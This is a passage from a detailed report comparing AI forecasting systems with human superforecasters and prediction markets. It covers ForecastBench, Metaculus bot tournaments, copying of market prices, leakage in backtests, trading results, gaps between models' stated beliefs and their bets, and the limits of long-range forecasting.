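| April 2026 | Market only, Brier Index (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.8 | Good Judgment |
| August 2026 | Market only, Brier Index | 75.6 | 76.6 (Cassi) | Dominus |

The July announcement came about ten months earlier than the institute had projected from its trend line in March. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall and got a p-value of 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, also too high to rule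 out equal accuracy.

A high p-value can mean either that two forecasters are equally good or that there are too few questions to reveal a difference. Dominus calculates that, on market questions, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.017, more than three times the difference between them. Cassi's first place on these questions is weak evidence that it is better than the superforecasters, but good evidence that it is not far behind. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

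A new round with superforecasters would help settle the matter. The institute planned one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at the institute, described AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on benchmarks like this one. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between Pro Forecasters on the platform Metaculus and a team of the best AI systems, which gives some independent support for a near tie.

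### The age of the human forecasts

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, responded to the announcement within days in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a "frozen human baseline" from 2024. The institute had listed this among its caveats, noting that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

Old forecasts can still be useful, however. Superforecasters' skill has probably not changed much in two years, so the comparison mainly needs a standard that has stayed constant. On market questions, that standard is the market's accuracy. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder than it was, and the adjustment understates the newer AI systems' performance, whereas it overstates their performance if markets have become less accurate. Nobody has shown whether markets have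 become more or less accurate.

Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from a set with many uncertain questions, since it is easier to improve on the market when the price is near 50%. Correcting for their mix of questions moves their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a slight improvement.

No adjustment can show how superforecasters would do with the tools of 2026, which include AI forecasters. The July 2024 baseline is therefore little evidence of how well the teams Narayanan and Kapoor meant, which use automated tools, would forecast.

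Good Judgment also objects to how the superforecasters worked. In April it wrote that they "did not work in teams", but the original study included group discussion. Its July description, that they worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", is more accurate. An average of about eight people answered each question, whereas a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16. Good Judgment also has colleagues challenge the group's reasoning and lets forecasters revise their answers as news arrives. ForecastBench therefore probably understates what a superforecasting team can do when a client pays for the full service. But the AI systems could not revise their forecasts after the deadline either, and nobody knows which side would gain more from revising.

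The superforecasters' advantage from pooling their answers has shrunk. Most early models answered alone, but xAI now averages eight answers and Cassi combines several models.

### Questions that suit machines

Dataset questions come with long records from which a model can work out how often something happens. Good Judgment argues that AI has a built-in advantage on these questions, and that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city. Developers also now know which data series the questions come from and can train their systems for them, while the superforecasters first saw the format in 2024.

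In the original study, superforecasters beat every model on dataset questions too, so the format alone did not put the models ahead. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute accepts much of the criticism. It regards market questions as in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about one-off events. That is why Cassi's first place on market questions attracted so much attention.

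Good Judgment replies that many market questions are dataset questions "in market clothing". It cites two examples from the institute's own post, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can base much of the answer to either on a sports database or a temperature series. Dominus found a different weakness, that about half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Those questions leave little to forecast, so the ranking of good forecasters depends on the other half.

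These criticisms limit what parity on ForecastBench shows more than they cast doubt on the parity itself. A model that equals superforecasters on questions about goals and temperatures may not do as well at judging how a new government will respond to its first crisis, where there is no data series to consult.

ForecastBench also leaves out kinds of question that matter for planning. In the original study, the models had to give probabilities for pairs of events, such as a recession and a record high in the stock market, and they did badly. The best model on these questions, GPT-4o, scored 0.130 when the researchers included them. The researchers had not asked superforecasters about the pairs, so they multiplied the superforecasters' forecasts for each event as if the two were unrelated. Even this crude method scored 0.076.

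Conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if the Democrats win an election, raise a similar problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested models on these questions in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Planners need conditional forecasts because choosing between actions means comparing what would follow from each. A shipping firm facing a strike, for example, has to compare what will happen if it reroutes its ships with what will happen if it waits.

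### Copying the market price

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on market questions, although developers had since released several newer models. GPT-4.5 was mostly repeating the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market price. Because markets are accurate, a model can score well by copying their prices without doing any forecasting of its own.

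Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention copying. Cassi's system does use the market price. If its own forecast is far from the market's, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. In the January results, this step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, when the superforecasters' lead was 0.017. But the superforecasters saw the price too, and some relied on it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A good forecaster should take the crowd's opinion into account, so what matters is whether they can improve on it.

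Dominus realised that the score for copying market prices can be calculated from ForecastBench's scoring rule. The adjusted score on a market question is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market price's. Anyone who submits the market price therefore gets exactly zero, which in August 2026 corresponded to a Brier Index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3. Dominus calls this level the copier line, and a forecaster below it would have done better by copying the price.

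Forecasters could copy either of two prices, so there are two copier lines. The scoring uses the price on the day of the deadline, but the price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate. On questions where both are known, the older price has a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. Copying the older price would give an index of about 70.9. The superforecasters, at 75.6, and Cassi, at 76.6, scored above both lines.

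Dominus examined 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did worse than the market price by more than chance could explain, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, among hundreds of forecasters who add nothing to the price, a few will look skilful through luck.

The institute's published method supports the central idea. Bastani and colleagues state that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions. A perfect copy of the market price therefore scores zero. They also confirm that the price in the prompt is typically ten days old. The test compared entries with a newer price that they were not shown, so Dominus's summary that 442 entries "scored worse than the price they were shown" is not quite right. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries are at or below the line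 for the newer price, and 75% are at or below the line for the older one. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because systems with search tools can look it up. The 527 entries span two years of models, so the count of 442 is weak evidence about the best current systems.

For those, the individual results are more informative. Without the correction, the p-value is 0.004 for Cassi's lead over the market and 0.017 for the superforecasters' lead. Dominus argues that leaving out the correction is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard before anyone made a forecast. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had already come top on much the same data.

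If Cassi's lead over the market is real, copying the market price can't explain it, because its system must have improved its forecasts by departing from that price. Such a lead seems to be recent. In April, the baseline using the newer price scored 76.3, and the best AI system on market questions scored 75.8.

Models without tools are much weaker. The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. By Dominus's calculation, they typically score 51.5 without the price, barely better than forecasting 50% on every question. With the price they score 68.1, still less than they would get by copying it.

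*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers, who build forecasting systems, first predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a model's forecast and measured how much the predictions improved. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench the improvement was close to zero, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026 even though the models got larger. Adding superforecasters' forecasts helped about 75 times as much, but this figure comes from the single round in which they took part. Systems that outside teams had equipped with search and other tools did somewhat better than plain models. This fits Cassi's result and suggests that research adds more information beyond the price than a larger model does.

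Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test as further evidence that AI relies on markets. By its account, the newspaper compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, and the AI only matched the market. According to the system's written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was better than the market's by less than 0.01. Interest-rate decisions are also a narrow test, since there are only about eight a year and traders follow them very closely.

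### Why tests on past questions are weaker

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so many researchers use a backtest instead. They take questions whose answers are already known and ask the model to forecast as if it were an earlier date. This gives immediate results, but the answers can leak to the model.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this leakage happens. A model that searches the web may find reports written after the event. And because developers train each new model on more recent text, its training data may already contain the answer to a question that last year's model had to forecast. For example, a model trained on text written after the 2022 World Cup can recall that Argentina won. Paleka and colleagues conclude that leakage makes it hard to trust claims that models match or exceed human forecasters, and they also doubt that scores on such tests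 carry over to real-world forecasting.

The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a test compiled in 2026 includes only resolved questions and asks whether a certain prime minister will leave office before 2030, the answer has to be yes, because otherwise the question would still be open. HINDCAST may have a milder version of this problem. It selected its questions using a program that was given each outcome and checked whether earlier Reddit posts contained strong evidence about it. This probably favours models that can search those posts, because it removes questions for which little evidence was available.

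Keeping later information out of a forecasting test takes a lot of work. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let agents search for material from before that date. An old web address may now show updated text, so a search engine's date filter was not enough. Another model, which did not see the question, therefore checked every page from the live web and withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. These included any page whose date was unclear, so some of them were harmless.

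With these precautions, searching still improved the forecasts of all eight models. The three best agents scored slightly above the market on the 54 questions that had a market price. This agrees with the latest ForecastBench results, but 54 questions is a small sample, and some questions in the full set were written with the outcomes visible. The agents also did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the 287 questions. When the researchers traced the mistakes, they found agents trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements, following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and applying correct evidence to the wrong case.

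*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that several papers have claimed from backtests that models beat superforecasters, and that many of these papers acknowledge problems with leakage. Even a little leakage can produce a small lead. The AIA Forecaster, a system that Alur and colleagues described in 2025, reportedly scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions on which superforecasters scored 0.111. If it was really only as good as they were, but leaked pages gave it the answers to 3% of the questions, it would score 0.97 × 0.111, or about 0.108, which accounts for the entire lead. This calculation doesn't show that leakage occurred. Cassi's result is better evidence of parity, because its system made its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

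## Forecasting tournaments and betting for money

ForecastBench can only compare current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, but in Metaculus tournaments, people and AI systems predict the same events at the same time. In the two latest tournaments, a team of the best AI systems scored almost as well as a team of Pro Forecasters. Some developers have bet money on their systems' forecasts, but profits depend on luck and bet size as well as accuracy.

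### How FutureEval compares bots with people

In February, Metaculus (2026) relaunched its tests of AI forecasting as FutureEval. It includes a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt, and bot tournaments with $175,000 a year in prizes. The bots are programs that use one or more language models to research questions and submit forecasts.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes how Metaculus compared bots with Pro Forecasters in spring 2026. The 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus also gave about a third of the questions, chosen at random, to ten Pros. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' answers.

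Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. If it had used the shared questions, the team would have included bots that happened to be lucky on them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 72%, the score is −10.5.

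| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots showed no progress over the first four tournaments. Their score even fell, although the intervals are so wide that the bots may have been about 15 points behind the Pros throughout. They then improved sharply between the mid-2025 and spring 2026 tournaments. This is unlikely to be chance, because the two intervals don't overlap. In February Metaculus had projected that AI would not pass the Pros until mid-2027, but it based this on single models with a standard prompt, while the bot team pools ten systems that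 are more elaborate.

Wilson reports that the Pros led by only 0.26 points in the summer tournament, with a p-value of 0.935. The result is also consistent with a true lead of about six points for either team, so, as on ForecastBench, the high p-value does not prove that the two sides are equal. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, with a wider interval.

Confirming a small lead would take years. In spring the score had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions, so it would take roughly 800 questions to distinguish a steady lead of 1.25 points from zero. That is about eight tournaments at the 99 questions the Pros answered in spring, and developers would have replaced their bots several times by then. However, both 2026 results rule out a gap as large as the one in mid-2025.

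In spring the Pros scored higher than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. This can happen when one side is more confident. Suppose the Pros give an event a 97% chance and the bots give it 92%. The Pros win by 5 points if it happens and lose by 98 if it doesn't.

### Individuals, larger teams and types of question

People still lead in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Luck affects these rankings more than it affects the team comparison.

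The Pros could read each other's forecasts, so their individual scores probably also reflect some teamwork. The bots worked separately, so they had more to gain from pooling their forecasts. Against the Pro team in spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Larger teams did worse. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, partly because it included many weak ones. Bots also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what even good ones can add. In the simulated markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents were all right or all wrong about a question much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. If each pair of forecasters has errors with correlation *ρ*, then *N* equally good forecasters are worth only

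*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and 274 are worth just under 2.

In spring, the bot team led by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. In the second quarter of 2025 it had trailed on all three, by 23.2 points on numeric questions, 14.8 on yes-or-no and 32.9 on multiple-choice. The differences in spring may be noise, as there were only nine multiple-choice questions.

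The format may also have helped the bots on numeric questions. If the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot can submit a forecast with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between. This raises its score without better foresight. People can't easily do the same because they enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

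### How a forecasting bot works

Metaculus runs simple bots as a baseline. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. The bot searches the news and gives a model a summary and the exact rules for deciding the answer. Its prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability. The bot repeats the forecast five times and combines the results.

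The leading bots do more at each stage. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several kinds of search in parallel, according to its developer. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question and has a model read them. Models then make several forecasts, and the program checks that they follow the platform's rules and combines them.

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some companies have models from different developers investigate separate parts of a question, collect data and debate the answer. For a question about a port strike, one agent might look up how often similar disputes have led to strikes while another follows the current talks. The British company Mantic also gives its system paywalled specialist data.

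Many bots adjust the combined forecast before submitting it. One method corrects for overconfidence using the log-odds of a probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit the bot's past results. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, a forecast of 95% becomes 91%. When Metaculus applied such a correction to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by an average of 0.016.

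Some developers also cap their forecasts, because misreading a single question can wipe out a season's gains. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, raising a forecast from 97% to 99.5% gains 2.5 points if the event happens and loses 179 if it doesn't.

### What the scaffold adds to the model

Without doing any research, models forecast only a little better than a simple rule. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of events that happened would have scored 0.216. Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones. All six models are now old, and the test did not compare their forecasts with market prices.

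Search improves on this, and more elaborate scaffolds have recently started to outperform basic search. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat a plain bot built on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Before then, a good model with a short prompt could come close to winning. One of Metaculus's baseline bots finished first in the first quarter of 2025, and another finished second in the next quarter. In spring 2026, the best baseline bot came 18th.

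Part of that fall is probably due to newer models rather than better scaffolds. Metaculus keeps each of its bots unchanged all season, while other developers can switch to a new model as soon as it comes out. The best baseline bot in spring used GPT-5.1, and nine of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4. Of the features surveyed, using GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a bot's score, although none of the correlations was significant after correcting for the number of tests. In November Astral Codex Ten estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

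Good scaffolds are not expensive to build, however much they contribute to the forecasts. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament. A government or firm that wants forecasts this good therefore doesn't need its own large AI laboratory, but it does depend on the companies that supply the models.

### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. It was the first time an AI system had won. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that building it had taken less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. The bot finished ahead of entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

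The Cup is a weaker test than FutureEval's match between teams. It has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, so luck strongly affects the top rankings. In FutureEval's spring ranking of individuals, the top ten were within five points of one another after 99 questions, and each score had a margin of error of at least six points. The margins would be larger with half as many questions. Preseen came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer one. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such placings to "exhibition results".

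The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and many of them answer few of the questions. In the spring Cup, a baseline bot finished 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants that had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favors a program that can update every forecast daily, since most people don't have time to do that.

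The Cup's questions all resolve within about four months. Winning it shows that a bot can follow the news and judge what will happen over a few months, but not that it can forecast years ahead, which many governments and firms need for planning.

### Trading profits and luck

Prediction markets are a harder test than most tournaments, because traders make money only by forecasting more accurately than the market price. Two trading results from 2026 attracted attention. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch gained 6% between June and September on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history.

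FutureSearch's gain is small enough to be luck. A trader with no skill who made 100 bets of $1,000, each with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it, would have about a 30% chance of gaining $6,000 or more. FutureSearch's actual bets will have had different odds and sizes, but a few months of modest profit is too little evidence to distinguish skill from luck.

The Preseen developer's return is much harder to get by luck. If prices are fair, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in *k* chance of multiplying their money by *k*, and here *k* is about 55,000. But a large market has many traders, and people hear about the winners. Among a million unskilled traders who all took the boldest risks, about 18 could be expected to do this well. The developer was already building forecasting systems for a living, which makes skill a more plausible explanation than it would be for an anonymous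 winner. Even so, a return like this depends on which bets the trader chose and how much money they put into each, so it is weak evidence of how accurate an average forecast was. The results of every AI trader, including the failures, would be better evidence.

In the Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, AI only matched the market. Good Judgment says the newspaper used past meetings, with controls against leakage. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the AI's estimate fell below 90% for a time, while the market was in the low 90s. That small difference would have led a trader following the AI at that point to bet against a cut and lose. A trader following the superforecasters, who were certain of a cut, would have paid a little over 90 cents for a contract that soon paid a dollar.

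### Where models disagree with market prices

Being more accurate than the market is different from making money from it, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 paper about the benchmark Prophet Arena, measures both. It scores each model's probabilities against the outcomes, then simulates trades at Kalshi's prices. It defines a model's edge as its probability divided by the market's. A model that gives 15% to an event priced at 10 cents has an edge of 1.5, so if that probability is correct, the bet returns $1.50 on average for each dollar. A model that gives 90% to an event priced at 85 cents also differs from the market by five percentage points, but its edge is only 1.06.

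Models seem to do best where the market is most uncertain. In *TimeSeek* (2026), seven of ten models were more accurate than the market price when it was close to 50%, but all ten were less accurate when it was near 0% or 100%. Claude was the strongest model on the uncertain markets. When its forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points, it won 80.9% of the time on the most uncertain markets and 19.8% of the time on the near-certain ones. These rates come from only 68 and 81 cases, respectively, but the difference is too large to be noise if the cases were independent.

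A sensible trader would therefore be suspicious when a model's forecast is far from a near-certain price. The model may have found something everyone else missed, but more often it has probably misread the rules or overlooked news. Still, someone who buys contracts at 10 cents makes money by being right more than one time in ten, so even a 19.8% win rate could be profitable at low enough prices.

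*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker over the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions, and none beat the market. They differed much more in calibration and betting discipline.

These results are compatible with the ForecastBench finding that plain models add little to the market price. That finding is an average over many questions on which the price is already nearly right, and a model could still have useful information about the uncertain ones. But a trader would have to know in advance when to trust the model over the market to profit from that information.

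### When agents bet against their own forecasts

A good forecast can still lose money if the bets are the wrong size. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and its true chance of paying a dollar is 60%. A standard rule, the Kelly criterion, gives the share of one's money to bet in order to make it grow fastest in the long run:

(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*),

where *p* is the probability and *q* is the price. Here that is 20%, and over 100 such bets a typical trader would end up with about 7.5 times the original sum. A trader who had exactly the same forecasts but bet half of their money each time would typically lose about 97% of it.

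Several papers have found that language models' actions do not always follow from their beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models for probabilities and had them make decisions framed in several ways, including as a bet. The researchers fitted a curve to the decisions to estimate the probability at which each model switched from one choice to the other. The more capable models' stated probabilities contained a lot of information about the outcomes, and the models' choices varied with their beliefs. But the models did not behave as if they recalled the stated probability and then applied the rule they had been given. Caution about risk, which is not necessarily a mistake, could explain some of the differences in betting.

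*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a model's stated probability includes everything the model is acting on. The tester records the probability, the model's action and the true answer, which the model has not seen. If the probability captures all the relevant beliefs, knowing the action as well shouldn't help predict the answer. If it does help, the model was acting on information that its stated probability left out.

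A third approach decodes a model's beliefs from its internal activity rather than its statements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used this approach to measure how far each of an agent's actions departed from the one its beliefs favoured. Letting the model reason first reduced this gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded beliefs became less certain. These experiments did not involve money, but they suggest that longer reasoning would reduce but not eliminate the same gap in betting.

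Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing agents and so has a commercial interest in the results, ran 56 agents that bet on World Cup matches on Polymarket. It announced that 24% of their bets went against the outcome the agent's own reasoning favoured, and that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets according to their stated probabilities.

In betting, a scaffold can avoid much of this problem by having the model supply only a probability, which ordinary code compares with the price to work out the stake. This is harder outside a market, where there is no posted price.

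## How far ahead events can be predicted, and whether people are near the limit

AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on forecasting questions that mostly resolve within a few months. Governments and large firms also make plans that take years, such as building a port or joining an alliance, so their planners need to know whether this accuracy extends to forecasts made years ahead. It also matters whether any person or AI system could do much better than today's best forecasters.

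### Human accuracy over years

According to Hindustan Times, Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict them 60 days ahead.

There is much less evidence about forecasts made more than a year ahead. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions with scorable forecasts from five years before the outcome. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found few usable studies of forecasts over a decade or more, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to score.

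The choice of questions also hides how much harder it is to predict further ahead. The blogger niplav analysed Metaculus and an older site, PredictionBook, and found that early forecasts on a question were generally less accurate than later ones. But forecasts were generally more accurate on questions that ran for longer. A likely reason is that people ask easier questions when they look further ahead. For example, whether a country will still exist in ten years is easier to predict than who will win its next election.

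*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using the same questions over several time spans. Forty-seven forecasters, in 1988 and 1997, estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. Some specialised in these subjects, and the others were well-educated generalists. The table gives their Brier scores, along with the score for always forecasting the share of events that happened. That is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known the share in advance.

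| Subject and span | Share that happened | Always forecasting that share | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

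All the scores get worse with distance, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes outcomes more variable. Comparing forecasters with the fixed share allows for this. On nuclear weapons, specialists still had half the error of the fixed share at 25 years. On borders, forecasters had about a third less error than the fixed share at five years but only about an eighth less at 25, and specialists did no better than generalists. How far ahead people can predict therefore depends heavily on the subject.

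These results probably make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and the nuclear results depend on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so a careful team might have done better.

Long spans also invite a mistake in arithmetic. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

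1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

A 20% risk over five years compounds to 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates for the longer periods by too little. An AI system could avoid this mistake without special insight into politics, although the compounding formula is wrong if the risk changes over time.

In a newer test, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was only weak evidence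 that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The superforecasters had earned their title on questions that mostly resolved within a year, and their results over about three years are a reason not to assume that their skill carries over to longer forecasts. They gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so expecting faster progress in general would not have fixed their forecasts. But there were only 38 questions, and most concerned slow changes or unlikely events, for which it is hard to forecast better than by extrapolating trends.

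### Why AI forecasters have no long record

Nobody knows how quickly current models lose accuracy as they forecast further ahead. In ForecastBench's first round, Karger and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with superforecasters on dataset questions. The model's Brier score was worse at 30 days (0.163 against 0.121) and 180 days (0.110 against 0.082), but better at 90 days (0.151 against 0.172). Both the model and the superforecasters did best at 180 days, so the mix of questions probably affected the scores more than the time horizon did.

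Language models seem to do better against prediction markets when more time is left before an event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that several models beat the market price well before an event, but the market price beat them in the final hours because traders reacted faster to news. This is encouraging for planners, but it doesn't show how models do over years. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used language models to combine experts' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. The combination beat a simple average one year ahead, but at two years the advantage was smaller and often not statistically significant. The paper attributes this to the experts' own forecasts, which were worse at two years and gave the models less useful information.

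ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment points out that only a fraction have resolved, and most of those covered short periods. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. The newspaper adds that good AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test. Waiting will help only partly, because a model that makes a five-year forecast today will be obsolete by the time its forecast can be scored.

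Testing today's models on past decades would be quicker, but their training data already describes what happened. An alternative is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913, the year before the First World War began. Events after 1913 were more surprising to the model than earlier ones, as expected. But it answered only 43% of questions correctly on an easy science test, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model, so its failure to foresee a war would be weak evidence about what a good model could have foreseen. It is also difficult to keep later information out of the training text. Luo and colleagues note that an earlier model with a supposed cutoff of 1930 could name the American president of 1936.

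### What tournaments leave out

Planners need conditional forecasts to compare possible actions, but two forecasters can get the same score on ordinary measures while seriously disagreeing about those conditionals. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. The first thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it survives. The second thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it survives. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, so both would have received a Brier score of 0.67. Yet they would have given very different advice about an aid package that was certain to keep the regime in power. If the aid changed nothing else, the first would expect a 90% chance of a nuclear North Korea and the second a 20% chance.

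Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one course of action is ever taken. Organisers can ask a question such as "If the firm reroutes its ships, will its cargoes arrive late?" and cancel it if the firm does not reroute. But even an accurate answer can mislead the firm. Suppose it reroutes only when talks with the union collapse, and 30% of its cargoes then arrive late, compared with 5% when talks go well and it keeps its usual routes. Rerouting may have helped, since 80% of cargoes might have been late if the firm had kept its usual routes after the talks collapsed, but someone comparing the 30% and 5% figures would conclude that rerouting causes delays. To find out what rerouting does, the firm would have to decide at random whether to reroute in similar situations, which is rarely practical for important decisions.

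Tournament forecasters are also given their questions, whereas a strategist has to notice which questions matter. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander suggests that a better forecaster might have spotted the risk of a pandemic like COVID-19 before anyone thought to write a question about it. Brier scores don't measure this ability. A test could ask a system to name the most important risks of the coming year and check afterwards which ones it missed. The test would have to limit the length of the list, since a list of ten thousand risks would miss very little without being useful.

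### Irreducible error

Suppose a union will decide whether to strike by tossing a fair coin tomorrow. Today the best possible forecast is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25, and all of that error is irreducible. Once the union has tossed the coin but not announced the result, everyone outside the room still scores 0.25, but their error is now due to ignorance, since someone who saw the coin can score zero.

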